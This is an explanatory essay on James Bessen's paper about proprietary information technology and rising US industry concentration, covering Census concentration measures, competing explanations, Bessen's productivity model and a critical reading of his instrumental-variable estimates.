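# James Bessen's paper on information technology and industry concentration

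## What the paper asks and how much concentration has risen

*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* is a paper by the economist James Bessen about why the largest firms in US industries have gained market share over the past few decades. It was published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in August 2020, after circulating as a working paper for almost three years. Bessen heads the Technology & Policy Research Initiative at Boston University and has also run a software company, according to his university staff profile. He made a similar case in his book *The New Goliaths* (2022).

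Industry concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of an industry's sales, has been rising in the United States since about 1980. This could mean that competition has weakened and that antitrust law, which governs monopolies and mergers, needs to change. Bessen proposes that the cause is instead proprietary IT, meaning software systems that a firm builds or commissions for its own use and does not sell to rivals. Such systems could make the top firms more productive than the rest and so raise their share of sales. He estimates that proprietary IT accounts for most of the growth in concentration and that firms invest $250 billion a year in proprietary software.

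Bessen wrote the first draft in September 2017 under the title *Information Technology and Industry Concentration*. He posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, that October, and dated a further draft 1 December 2017. The latest SSRN revision, from June 2019, and the journal version are titled *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, which puts what Bessen wants to explain before his proposed cause. The question did not change, and the first draft's abstract already opened with it.

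The claims changed a little between versions. In an older abstract, which Boston University's repository still displays, Bessen also linked software to rising operating margins (operating income divided by sales) and gave software a larger role than a general decline in competition. The journal's abstract omits margins. Bessen attributes "much" of the growth in concentration to proprietary IT in the SSRN abstract and "most" of it in the journal's.

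### What the concentration ratio counts

Bessen uses the four-firm concentration ratio, which is the percentage of an industry's sales made by its four largest firms. Suppose an industry sells $100 million of goods a year, and its four largest firms sell $20 million, $10 million, $6 million and $4 million, so the ratio is 40 percent. If the top four sell $44 million of the same total five years later, the ratio has risen by 4 percentage points, whether or not they are the same four firms.

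The four-firm ratio doesn't show how the top four firms divide their share. It is 40 percent whether each firm has 10 percent of sales or one has 37 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index distinguishes these cases because it sums the squares of every firm's share, which gives large firms more weight. The Census Bureau publishes that index for only some industries, which is one reason researchers in this debate so often use four-firm ratios.

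The underlying figures come from the Economic Census, which the Census Bureau conducts every five years. It covers all establishments (each shop, factory or office) in selected sectors and records their sales, their employment and the firm they belong to. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) uses six of those sectors, which together make up about 80 percent of US employment and GDP. The Bureau assigns each establishment to an industry, so a company that owns both factories and shops has its sales split between manufacturing and retail.

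The industries are defined by codes in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). A two-digit code covers a whole sector, such as utilities, and a six-digit code covers the narrowest class. The level matters a great deal. Atkinson and Lage de Sousa (2021), in *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, point out that toasters and ovens share a four-digit class, as do machines for processing food and machines for making semiconductors. Even six-digit classes can be too broad, and one includes mouthwash, sunscreen and hair dye. Others are too narrow, such as the class for geothermal power stations, which sell the same electricity as gas-fired ones.

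### How large the rise is

In the December 2017 draft, Bessen starts from a rise in industry concentration of roughly 4 to 5 percentage points in most sectors since the early 1980s. In his sample, the concentration ratio averages 27.9 percent and rose by 0.97 points from 2002 to 2007. At that pace, it would rise by almost 6 points over thirty years.

Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes a radical tightening of antitrust law, dispute that concentration has risen much. They matched 851 six-digit industries between 2002 and 2017 and found that the average concentration ratio rose from 34.3 to 35.3 percent. Concentration rose in 55 percent of the industries and fell in the rest. Some industries changed far more (the top four taxi firms' share of sales rose from 17.6 to 77.2 percent), but in the 115 industries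 that started at 60 percent or more, the ratio fell by 4 points on average.

Atkinson and Lage de Sousa add that many increases in concentration were from one low level to another. The top four furniture and home furnishings retailers tripled their market share between 1997 and 2012, but only from 6.5 to 19.4 percent. This is a fair point against anyone who sees monopoly in such figures. It matters less for Bessen, who wants to know why the leaders gained on everyone else, because a gain of that size still needs an explanation.

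The newest figures come from the 2022 Economic Census. The Census Bureau announced its concentration tables in April 2025 in *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available*. In ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), Castiglia, Balbontin and Long compare 889 industries and find that the average concentration ratio rose from 34.3 percent in 2017 to 34.6 percent in 2022, while the median fell from 32 to 30.6 percent. In 42 of these industries, the top four firms held 80 percent or more. The industry class that includes web search portals had one of the largest increases, over 35 percentage points.

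These averages depend partly on how industries are grouped. ITIF's average for 2017 is 35.3 percent in its first study and 34.3 percent in its second. The Bureau revises the NAICS codes with each census, and the two studies had to merge different sets of classes to make their years comparable. Regrouping can therefore move the average by about as much as the total change ITIF measured from 2002 to 2017.

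American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* gives averages without any regrouping:

| Census year | Average four-firm ratio (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 35.0 |
| 2007 | 36.8 |
| 2012 | 35.2 |
| 2017 | 34.8 |
| 2022 | 34.7 |

In the table, the average rose only from 2002 to 2007, the interval Bessen uses for his figure of 0.97 points. But the American Action Forum found an average increase of 2.6 points among industries whose codes exist in both 2002 and 2022. Changes in the list of industries may therefore explain part of the flatness in the table.

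Weighting is a bigger source of disagreement. ITIF takes a simple average, so newsprint mills count as much as supermarkets. Imagine an economy of two industries. One sells $100 billion a year, and its ratio rises from 20 to 40 percent. The other sells $1 billion, and its ratio falls from 60 to 40 percent. The simple average stays at 40 percent. If each industry is weighted by its sales, the average doubles from about 20 to 40 percent.

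Economists at the Federal Reserve (2023) weighted US industries by sales and found that between 1997 and 2017 the average four-firm share rose by 18.9 percentage points in retail, 11.7 in wholesale trade, 9.0 in finance and insurance and 8.8 in the information sector. It rose by only 1.5 points in manufacturing and fell by 5.4 in health care. Manufacturing is divided into many narrow industries, which make up at least 291 of the 889 in ITIF's latest count, so a simple average gives about a third of its weight to a sector where concentration changed little.

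Autor and colleagues also weight industries by sales, and use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale where 100 means a single seller. Their national figure rose from 4.4 in 1992 to 6.7 in 2017, an increase of about half. A weighted average can rise just because sales move into industries that were already concentrated, so they recalculated it with every industry's weight fixed at its 1992 level and found a somewhat smaller rise. Concentration seems to have risen substantially for the typical dollar of sales, but hardly at all since 2002 for the typical narrow industry.

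Some well-known studies use neither average and rely instead on Compustat, a database of companies listed on the stock market. Compustat is a poor substitute for Census data. The Federal Reserve economists found that the correlations between industry concentration ratios from the two sources are generally below 0.2, and they cite Bessen's paper among earlier warnings about such data.

### Imports, local markets and products

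The Census ratios cover only sales by establishments in the United States and leave out foreign goods. In an industry with heavy import competition, the ratio therefore overstates the top four firms' share of sales to American buyers. Covarrubias and colleagues, cited by Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, found that the share of the eight largest firms in manufacturing industries with high imports rose by 6.7 points from 1997 to 2012 on the ordinary measure, but by 1.6 points after adjusting for imports.

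ITIF made a similar correction for 297 industries, nearly all in manufacturing, by adding imports to total sales and subtracting exports. With the correction, the average ratio for 2022 is 36.6 percent instead of 42.6 percent, and it fell by 2 percentage points from 2017 to 2022 instead of rising by 0.4. The method is rough because it subtracts exports from the industry's total sales but not from the sales of the top four firms, so the ratio can exceed 100 percent in an industry that exports heavily. Imports also matter much less in retail, where the weighted rise was largest.

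A national concentration ratio can also rise while shoppers, who choose among nearby stores, gain more choice. If a hardware chain opens a branch in a town that had only one hardware store, the chain's national share rises and the town gains a second store. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that national concentration rose while local concentration fell in many industries. The largest firms contributed to both trends by opening in new places. When the economists left out the top firm in each of these industries, both the national rise and the local decline were smaller.

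Researchers disagree about whether local concentration fell. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that it did, but they used a commercial database with doubtful coverage of very small establishments and very large firms. Autor and colleagues used confidential Census records to calculate the index for each industry in each county. The index for employment fell from 33.3 in 1992 to 31.0 in 2017, while the index for sales rose from 41.2 to 44.6. They attribute the fall in employment concentration to jobs moving from manufacturing, where a few employers tend to dominate a county, to services. Within a given industry and county, both measures rose. Because the Census covers every employer in these sectors, Autor and colleagues probably have the better evidence on sales.

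NAICS classes also differ from antitrust markets. An antitrust market is a set of products that buyers treat as substitutes, in the area where they can buy them, while a NAICS class is defined by the producer's activity. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang redrew the boundaries around products as consumers see them. According to NBER's summary of their study, *Market Concentration Has Declined from the Consumer Perspective*, concentration measured this way has fallen, although the Census figures by sector have clearly risen.

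Bessen replies to such criticism that national ratios may still reflect important changes. That seems reasonable for his purpose. A retailer can use one stock-control system in every branch, so any advantage from the system should show up in the firm's national share, whatever happens to the number of shops in a particular town. However, the ratios alone cannot support a conclusion about market power in either direction.

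### A century of rising concentration

Most of this debate looks at a period that starts in 1980 or later, but the trend is much older. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised tax statistics that sort US corporations by size, from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over about the same period. The top 1 percent's share of sales, recorded since 1959, rose from 60 to 80 percent.

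The top 1 percent's share is a different measure from a four-firm ratio. The top 1 percent of 5.8 million corporations in 2010 is about 58,000 firms, and the tax data assign each company as a whole to its main industry. A growing number of tiny firms could also inflate the share, because the top 1 percent would then include more companies. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured the top 1 percent against the top 10 percent, and found the same upward trend. Their shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the Census ratios for 2012.

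The timing of the rise in concentration only partly supports Bessen's explanation. In manufacturing and mining, the rise was stronger before the 1970s, when few firms had much software, so proprietary IT cannot explain the whole trend. In services, retail and wholesale, it was stronger afterwards. The top 1 percent of trade corporations held 49 percent of the sector's assets in the 1930s, 54 percent in the 1970s and 86 percent in the 2010s, which fits a cause that arrived with computers. In their earlier draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) reported that concentration rose when and where industries invested more in research and IT, and they took this as a sign of growing economies of scale. The abstract of the published article does not include that claim.

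Concentration has also risen outside the United States. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) report that sales, net income and equity capital became more concentrated over the past century in economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. Employment concentration stayed stable in most cases, so large firms have often grown without adding staff proportionally.

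### The competing explanations

Economists have proposed several explanations other than Bessen's. One is that firms bought their competitors while antitrust enforcement grew more lenient. Another is regulation, which may burden small firms and newcomers more than established ones. Trade could also raise concentration if foreign competition drives weaker domestic producers out of business and leaves the survivors with a larger share of what remains. Markets may have come to reward the most productive firms more strongly, whatever the source of their productivity (the "superstar firm" explanation). Or competition may have weakened generally, allowing leading firms to charge higher markups (price divided by the cost of producing one more unit). Kwon and colleagues also list demographic change and low interest rates among the proposed causes.

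## How proprietary software could enlarge the leading firms

A small restaurant and a large chain can rent the same software for their tills. The supplier spreads the cost of writing it over thousands of customers, so neither restaurant gains an edge over the other. Walmart, by contrast, builds logistics systems for its own use, and its competitors cannot buy them. Bessen's explanation depends on this difference, because software can give the leading firms an advantage only if their rivals lack anything as good.

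Walmart spends over $10 billion a year on IT, according to Bessen and Wang's *The Intangible Divide* (2024). Its systems help it stock 140,000 products in a Supercenter, its largest type of store, and deliver them cheaply. Dollar General, a discount chain, carries 10,000 to 12,000 products in a store. It buys some packaged software but develops almost none of its own. Between 2013 and 2018 it advertised online for 18 software developers, while Walmart advertised for 4,131. Dollar General competes on location instead, with many more stores than Walmart, especially in rural towns.

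In the December 2017 draft, Bessen gives three reasons why proprietary IT might favour some firms over others. One is that a system costs a lot to write but little to run in one more place. A $50 million stock-control system costs $10,000 per store for a chain with 5,000 stores, but $1 million per store for a chain with 50. Another is network effects, which make a service more useful as more people use it. An online marketplace with many sellers attracts buyers, who attract more sellers.

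The remaining reason is that the necessary skills are scarce. Large IT projects often fail, even at companies that can afford them. In *Shocking Technology*, Bessen and Righi (2019) cite a McKinsey study of 5,400 projects that cost over $15 million each. About 17 percent went so badly that they threatened the company's existence.

### Who invests in proprietary software

The figure of $250 billion a year in Bessen's published abstract matches the Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate of private investment in proprietary software in 2016, which Bessen and Righi report as $250.4 billion. Such software made up 33 percent of investment in software and computers in 1985 and 55 percent by the time Bessen and Righi wrote. Jiang and Rubinton (2024), in *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope*, find that proprietary software rose from 2 percent of all US business investment in fixed assets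 in 1980 to over 8 percent in 2021.

Only about 3 percent of firms in Jiang and Rubinton's Census sample invest in custom software. Bessen and Wang found that the 250 firms that invested most in software of all types accounted for about two thirds of total software investment. Between 2008 and 2018, while the price of software fell by 16 percent, these top 250 firms increased their price-adjusted investment by 48 percent and all other firms together increased theirs by 6 percent. The leaders within each industry also increased their lead over other firms. Bessen has written that the top four firms by sales raised investment in their own software eightfold after 2000, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*.

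Bessen and Wang count only software that firms record as a capital asset. They consider this a good measure of innovation because most of it is new applications for internal use. When they add software that firms treat as a current expense, the top 250 firms are less dominant.

### From productivity to market share

Bessen's 2017 draft contains a simple model of how better software could turn into a larger market share. A firm's output Y depends on its productivity A and its variable labour V, meaning the workers it adds or cuts as output changes:

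Y = A·V^γ

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before. The firm also employs fixed labour F, which stays the same however much it produces. To sell more, it must lower its price, so its revenue R grows more slowly than its output:

R = D·Y^σ

Here D is the strength of demand for the firm's product. The parameter σ also lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when customers switch more readily to a cheaper seller. A price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity sold by about 5 percent if σ is 0.8 and by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5.

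Combining the two equations gives R = D·A^σ·V^(γσ). One more unit of variable labour therefore adds γσ·R/V to revenue. The firm hires until this equals the wage w, which means that variable wages always take the same fraction of revenue:

w·V = γσ·R

Replacing V with γσ·R/w in the combined equation and solving for R shows how revenue depends on productivity, if wages and demand stay the same:

R is proportional to A^(σ/(1−γσ))

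Suppose σ is 0.8 and γ is 0.75. Then γσ is 0.6 and the exponent is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so revenue rises with the square of productivity. Take an industry of 20 equal firms, each with sales of $100 million. If four of them become 10 percent more productive, their sales rise by 21 percent to $121 million each. Their joint share rises from 20 percent to about 23.2 percent, or $484 million of the industry's $2,084 million. A productivity advantage of 12 to 15 percent would raise their share by 4 to 5 percentage points, the increase Bessen set out to explain.

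The effect is this large because a more productive firm gets more output from the same workers and can also profit by cutting its price and hiring more workers. The effect depends heavily on how easily customers switch. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same 10 percent advantage would raise the four firms' share to only about 21.2 percent.

Operating margins rise too. Subtracting both kinds of wages from revenue and dividing by revenue gives:

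operating margin = 1 − γσ(1 + F/V)

If fixed labour is initially half as large as variable labour, the margin is 10 percent. When sales grow by 21 percent, variable labour grows by 21 percent as well, but fixed labour does not. F/V falls from 0.5 to about 0.41, and the margin rises to about 15.2 percent. (This leaves out any additional developers the firm needs for its new system, who would raise F and reduce the gain.)

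The markup, however, stays the same. Marginal cost, the wage divided by what one more worker produces, equals σ times the price. The markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, is therefore 1/σ, or 1.25 in the example, before and after the gain in productivity. The four leaders lower their prices by almost 5 percent. Their margins rise only because they spread their fixed costs over more sales, so higher margins in this model do not indicate greater power over prices.

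That result comes from the demand curve Bessen chose, not from anything about software. In other standard models, a firm's markup rises with its market share, so the same productivity gap would raise both.

### Why rivals do not copy

The model takes the productivity gap as given, so it doesn't explain why the other 16 firms don't build the same system and catch up. The three advantages Bessen lists partly explain this, and Bessen and Wang add that heavy investment by one firm can make investment less worthwhile for its rivals.

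In this account, new software earns a profit until a competitor's better technology makes it obsolete. A system that initially earns π a year is worth π/(r + δ), where r is the discount rate and δ is the yearly rate at which the profit shrinks. For example, a system that initially earns $10 million a year is worth $50 million if the discount rate is 5 percent and the profit shrinks by 15 percent a year. If a large rival's investments raise that 15 percent to 35 percent, the system's value drops to $25 million, and a firm that would have spent $30 million to build it no longer does.

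Cheaper software can therefore widen the gap between firms. When software prices fall, the leader invests more, which raises the risk of obsolescence for a smaller rival, so the rival may invest less than before. Dollar General could use better systems to offer more products, but many of them would compete with Walmart's, while Walmart faces no comparable threat from Dollar General.

Firms can also learn from their rivals' innovations, which has the opposite effect. To see which effect is stronger, Bessen and Wang used Census data on firms in most private industries and related each firm's investment to what others in its six-digit industry had spent the year before. Larger firms invested much more, and firms whose rivals spent heavily invested much less. Bessen and Wang used changes in the tax treatment of research to test whether rivals' spending caused the lower investment, and they conclude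 that it plausibly did. That test covers only research and development, so the evidence for software is a correlation.

Firms that reported no investment in self-developed software in a given year still made over half of all revenue in the sample, so the findings do not imply that firms without their own software will fail.

### What happens to firms that invest

Bessen and Righi tested whether building software makes a firm grow. They used public LinkedIn profiles from 2013 to work out how many software developers each company employed in each year from 1990 to 2012. They matched these data to Compustat's accounts for 4,262 companies, most of them American. They then looked for spikes, or years in which developers' share of a firm's workforce grew by more than 30 percent, for example from 1.00 to 1.35 percent. One of their examples is eBay, which spent $89 million on development staff and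 consultants in 2007 to improve its site and add products.

Bessen and Righi compared how firms changed after their largest spike with how other firms changed over the same period. Productivity rose by about 5 percent, revenue by 11 percent and employment outside software development by 7 percent. The productivity gain came almost at once and lasted at least five years. Both groups had followed similar trends before the spike, which makes it less likely that firms hired developers simply because they were already growing. Revenue rose about twice as much as productivity, much as in the worked example above, but one match with illustrative parameters is weak evidence for the model.

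Operating margins rose by 1.6 percentage points after a spike. Bessen and Righi interpret this as a rise in markups because in their model, which has no fixed costs, the margin depends only on the markup. In Bessen's 2017 model, the same rise could come from spreading fixed costs over more sales. Margins alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

The biggest problem for Bessen's argument is that the clearest gains were among newer public companies. Productivity rose by about 13 percent and revenue by about 44 percent among companies that had been on the stock market for five years or less, while neither change was statistically significant among older companies. Firms with hiring spikes were also smaller on average than firms without them. The revenue gain shrank from about 17 percent for spikes before 2002 to 6 percent for later ones, although productivity rose as much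 as before. Bessen and Righi point out that their method misses much of what the largest companies do, because a burst of hiring in one division barely changes the total. Even so, their results show that software helps firms grow but do not show that it helps the leaders most.

*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) addresses that question more directly, using Census records for 2004 to 2013 and measuring IT investment per employee. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in a ProMarket article that an additional $60 of IT investment per worker was associated, on average, with two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. The effect on revenue was greater for larger firms and statistically significant only for them.

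Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how IT might enlarge firms, and found that firms that invested more in it had more establishments and operated in more places and industries. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, used IT to copy one digital system into 4,000 pharmacies. A revised version of the paper, which adds Georgios Petropoulos as an author, presents a model in which IT lets a firm repeat the routines of its most efficient establishment in all its others. In the model, the firm's marginal cost falls and its sales grow faster than its staff. The 2023 abstract reported rising concentration in both sales and employment, but the revised one describes the effects on employment as smaller and more ambiguous.

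This supports Bessen on the point that Bessen and Righi's results do not support, but with two reservations. First, IT investment per employee includes equipment and software that any competitor can buy. Second, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on an industry's share of sedentary workers to separate cause from correlation, much as Bessen does, so a flaw in that method would affect both studies.

### Does the software have to be proprietary?

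IT that anyone can buy might also favour large firms. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) found in detailed data on French firms that as firms grow, their demand for IT rises faster than their demand for other inputs. They attribute this to larger organisations having more tasks to coordinate, which makes IT more useful to them. If IT makes up 2 percent of a small firm's costs and 6 percent of a large firm's, halving the price of IT saves the small firm 1 percent of its costs and the large firm 3 percent, even though both buy the same products.

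Lashkari and colleagues calculate that falling IT prices can explain much of the change in concentration in France. In an earlier presentation, *Information Technology & Returns to Scale* (2020), they estimated that these falling prices accounted for about half of the French trends they studied. Like Bessen, they treat IT as a major cause, but their explanation doesn't require the leading firms to own anything that their rivals cannot buy.

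Evidence on rented software suggests that the distinction matters. *Scaling up to the cloud* (2024) relates concentration in broad industries to the share of firms that use cloud services, which are computing power and software rented over the internet. Industries with more cloud users are more concentrated in the raw data, but less concentrated after controlling for other differences between industries, including overall IT use. Cloud services may help small firms more than large ones because they replace a large initial investment with a fee. The result is a correlation, and the implied reduction in concentration is modest.

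Jiang and Rubinton model the effect of custom software alone. In their model, a firm pays for a system once and can then use it in all its establishments. They fitted the model to 2018 Census data, then simulated the late 1980s by making custom software 63 percent more expensive. The simulated fall in price from the late 1980s to 2018 more than doubles the share of firms that use custom software. Firms that use it open more establishments, while other firms shrink because wages rise.

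Jiang and Rubinton attribute just over 20 percent of the rise in the top 1 percent of firms' share of sales to cheaper software. This is much less than Bessen's estimate that proprietary IT accounts for most of the rise in industry concentration. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Jiang and Rubinton look at the top 1 percent of all firms rather than the top four in each industry, and they count only the effect of falling prices. If software also became more useful over the period, its total contribution would be larger.

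## The data, the instrument and the estimates

Bessen's estimate that proprietary IT accounts for most of the rise in concentration comes from comparing industries. If proprietary software enlarges the leading firms, industries that build more of it should be more concentrated. In the December 2017 draft, Bessen tests this on 730 observations from the Economic Censuses of 2002, 2007 and 2012. Each observation is one industry in one census year, so there are about 240 industries per year. He leaves out industries that produce IT, where developers mostly write software for sale.

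Outside manufacturing, the Census Bureau also reports how many establishments and employees the top firms have, so Bessen can compare the leaders with the rest. In the September 2017 draft, he took his concentration figures only from these three censuses. By December he had added 1977 manufacturing figures, from before most firms had computers, and these became an important check on his method.

### How IT share stands in for proprietary software

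Bessen measures proprietary IT by IT share, the percentage of an industry's hours worked by software developers, systems analysts and similar staff. He uses this measure because firms that build their own software usually employ developers, while firms that buy it off the shelf have little need for them. The average IT share in his sample is 2.2 percent. Tambe and Hitt used a similar measure in 2012 to study productivity.

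Firms can also hire outside contractors to write software, and IT share does not count those contractors' staff. Bessen replies that industries that buy more IT systems also tend to develop more in-house. He also notes that custom and self-developed applications made up 73 percent of US software investment in 2014, so a measure of software work should mostly capture proprietary systems.

IT share has a correlation of 0.42 with official software figures, so the two measures have only about 18 percent of their variation in common (0.42 squared). They are clearly related, but an industry can rank high on one and low on the other.

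A bigger limitation is that IT share is an average for the whole industry. It is the same whether the top four firms employ all the developers or every firm employs a few, but Bessen's explanation predicts rising concentration only in the first case. When Jiang and Rubinton alter their model so that every firm uses custom software, a fall in its price makes sales less concentrated.

Jiang and Rubinton also found that, among firms that invest in custom software, those with more establishments spend a smaller part of their capital budgets on it. Because such firms use one system across many establishments, IT share may understate the importance of proprietary software in industries where large chains dominate.

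### Why Bessen uses seated work

A simple correlation between IT share and concentration could mislead because concentration may increase IT use, rather than the other way around. Bessen points out that industries with large establishments may have needed computers more to manage production. He cites the economist Richard Schmalensee, who complained in 1989 that almost all the variables in an earlier generation of cross-industry studies had this problem. A third factor, such as the growth of national brands, could also raise both concentration and the demand for software.

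Bessen therefore uses an instrumental variable, which must affect IT share but not affect concentration in any other way. His instrument is the sedentariness index, the share of an industry's workers in jobs rated as seated work in 1977. Seated workers can use a computer more easily, so industries with many such jobs had more reason to adopt IT when it became cheap. Whether people sat or stood should not in itself affect how large the top four firms became.

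Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that industries with a high index average a 3 percent IT share and a 30 percent concentration ratio, while industries with a low index average 1 percent and 27 percent. IT share differs by 2 points and concentration by 3 points, so the instrumented estimate is 3/2, or 1.5 points of concentration for each point of IT share. The calculation ignores differences in IT share that are unrelated to seated work, including those that arise because large firms need more computers.

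Bessen can't directly test whether seated work affects concentration only through IT, so he runs a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. If seated work favoured large firms for reasons unrelated to computers, the index should also have predicted concentration in 1977. The 1977 coefficient for manufacturing industries is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.21, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For 2002–2012 it is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.12.

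The 95 percent range for the 1977 estimate, about two standard errors on either side, runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so some relation may already have existed. But the two coefficients differ by 0.61, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference if the estimates are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

How Bessen built the index is a more serious concern. According to July 2025 slides by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who borrowed his instrument, he combined ratings for nearly 14,000 jobs with the mix of occupations in each industry. The ratings are based on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of occupations, and may predate the spread of computers. The occupation mix comes from the 2000 population census, which was taken after computers had begun to spread.

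By 2000, IT could have changed industries' mix of jobs, for instance by replacing people who worked standing up. Developers also work sitting down, so they raise the index in industries that employ many of them, unless Bessen excluded them from the count. In the placebo test, job patterns from 2000 describe the industries of 1977 less accurately than those of 2002–2012, and this alone would weaken the coefficient for the earlier period. An index based on each industry's occupations in 1977 would be more convincing.

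### What the regressions show

Using ordinary regression on the whole sample, Bessen estimates that an industry whose IT share is 1 point higher has a four-firm concentration ratio 1.99 points higher, with a standard error of 0.56. The instrumented estimate is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.71. One would expect a lower instrumented estimate if concentration also encourages firms to use IT, but the two estimates differ by less than either standard error, so they provide little evidence of such an effect.

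Bessen also looks at the change in concentration from 2002 to 2007. For each additional point of IT share, the concentration ratio rose by 0.83 points more, with a standard error of 0.17. Unlike the other two estimates, this one removes permanent differences between industries. For example, a narrowly defined industry tends to have a high concentration ratio in every census, whatever its firms do with software.

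Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar pattern for 2004 to 2013. Concentration rose faster in industries that increased their IT investment faster, on all three measures of concentration they tried. This makes it less likely that Bessen's result depends on the years he studied or on counting developers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure investment in all IT.

Bessen compares the top four firms with the rest on sales per establishment and sales per worker, because industry averages do not show whether the leading firms were the ones that benefited. In his model, more productive firms have higher sales per establishment and per worker.

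Establishment size helps distinguish this explanation from growth by acquisition. If four chains have 100 shops each and every shop sells $5 million a year, the chains together sell $2 billion, or 25 percent of an industry with $8 billion in annual sales. If each chain then buys 20 similar shops from rivals outside the four, their joint share rises to 30 percent but the average shop is no larger. If better software instead lets each existing shop take $1 million of sales from those rivals, the joint share also rises to 30 percent, but sales per shop rise by 20 percent.

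In the first draft, Bessen reports that industries with higher IT use had larger establishments and higher sales per worker among their top four firms, in absolute terms and relative to other firms. In the published abstract, he likewise concludes that the top four benefit disproportionately. This finding bears more directly on his explanation than a link between IT use and concentration alone, because it concerns the gap between the top four and other firms.

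Sales per worker is a rough guide to productivity, though. A firm can raise it by hiring a contractor to do its cleaning or by selling more expensive goods. The Census Bureau's figures for top firms also leave out manufacturing, the only sector in the placebo test, so Bessen's best check on the instrument and his most direct evidence about top firms come from different sectors.

### How much of the rise IT accounts for

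Multiplying the average IT share by the instrumented estimate (2.2 × 1.53) gives IT a contribution to concentration of about 3.4 percentage points. That is between two thirds and five sixths of the 4 to 5 points Bessen set out to explain, which is consistent with his claim that IT accounts for most of them.

That word appears in both the first draft's introduction and the journal's abstract, but Bessen seems to have grown more confident about the cause. In September 2017, he wrote only that the instrument gave "some evidence that the relationship is causal". In the journal's abstract, he describes a "strong link". The published article uses several instrumental-variable regressions and gives a range of 3 to 5 percentage points since 1980, which includes the draft's 3.4 points.

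The same multiplication for each of the draft's estimates shows how uncertain the contribution is:

| Estimate | Coefficient (standard error) | Contribution at an IT share of 2.2 percent | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.99 (0.56) | 4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.8 |
| Instrumented regression | 1.53 (0.71) | 3.4 points | 0.3 to 6.4 |
| Four-digit industries only | 0.54 (0.33) | 1.2 points | −0.2 to 2.6 |
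| Change from 2002 to 2007 | 0.83 (0.17) | 1.8 points in five years | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The instrumented range runs from almost none of the rise to more than all of it, and even this may be too narrow. Industries in the same sector resemble one another, so the 730 observations contain less information than 730 independent ones would. Some of Bessen's standard errors allow for this by grouping industries into sectors. But with only about seven groups, an estimate should be at least about 2.45 times its standard error to count as statistically significant, instead of the usual 1.96. The instrumented estimate falls short at 2.15 times its standard error, while the estimate for 2002–2007 is almost five times its standard error.

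The result for four-digit industries is harder to reconcile with "most". These industries make up more than half of the sample, yet they imply a contribution of only 1.2 points, about a quarter of the rise, and the range includes zero. The higher figure for the full sample must therefore depend heavily on the remaining industries. Many of these are probably broader, three-digit classes, in which the top four firms are less likely to compete with one another. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect could be the same in both groups, but if the four-digit figure is right, IT contributed to the rise without being its main cause.

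The multiplication also assumes that IT share was zero in about 1980, although firms already employed programmers then. If it was 0.7 percent (an invented figure), IT share has grown by 1.5 points, and the contribution falls to about 2.3 points, or roughly half of the rise.

A single average also doesn't fit every sector. According to figures from Autor and colleagues that Bessen cites in his first draft, the top four firms' share rose between 1982 and 2012 by 4.5 points in manufacturing, 4.4 in services, 2.1 in wholesale trade and 15.0 in retail. A contribution of 3.4 points equals about three quarters of the rise in manufacturing or services, but less than a quarter of the rise in retail, the sector of Bessen's best-known example, Walmart. For IT to explain even half of the retail increase at 1.53 points per point of IT share, retailers would need an average IT share of almost 5 percent,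 more than twice the sample average.

The estimate for 2002–2007, by contrast, explains too much. It implies that IT raised the average concentration ratio by 1.8 points in five years, while the actual increase was 0.97 points. Even the bottom of the range, 1.1 points, is higher than that. Other forces could have lowered concentration by almost a point over the same period. The regression may also exaggerate the total effect of IT, because it only shows how industries with more IT differed from industries with less. Turning that difference into a contribution to the average requires assuming that IT had no effect on an industry with no IT staff.

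The estimates for levels and changes are also hard to reconcile. If each point of IT share adds 0.83 points of concentration every five years, the whole difference of 1.53 points between industries would have taken about nine years to build up. Firms had been using computers for much longer than that by 2002. Either the effect came late, or concentration in IT-intensive industries grew unusually fast between 2002 and 2007. The second explanation is plausible because the American Action Forum's averages rose only in that interval.

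### Whether the instrument isolates proprietary IT

Seated work encourages the use of all kinds of IT, not only software that a firm builds for itself. An insurance office will buy more standard computers and packaged programs than a sawmill, even if it employs no developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same index as an instrument for total IT spending per worker and find that the two are strongly correlated. The index can't be a valid instrument for both proprietary IT and IT in general if each has its own effect on concentration.

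Suppose that a higher index raises IT share by 1 point and also leads firms to buy more standard software. Suppose too that concentration then rises by 1.5 points, 1 from the proprietary systems and 0.5 from the standard software. Bessen's method would attribute all 1.5 points to IT share. But according to *Scaling up to the cloud*, cloud services help small firms grow more than large ones. If standard software generally had that effect, the method would instead understate the effect of proprietary systems.

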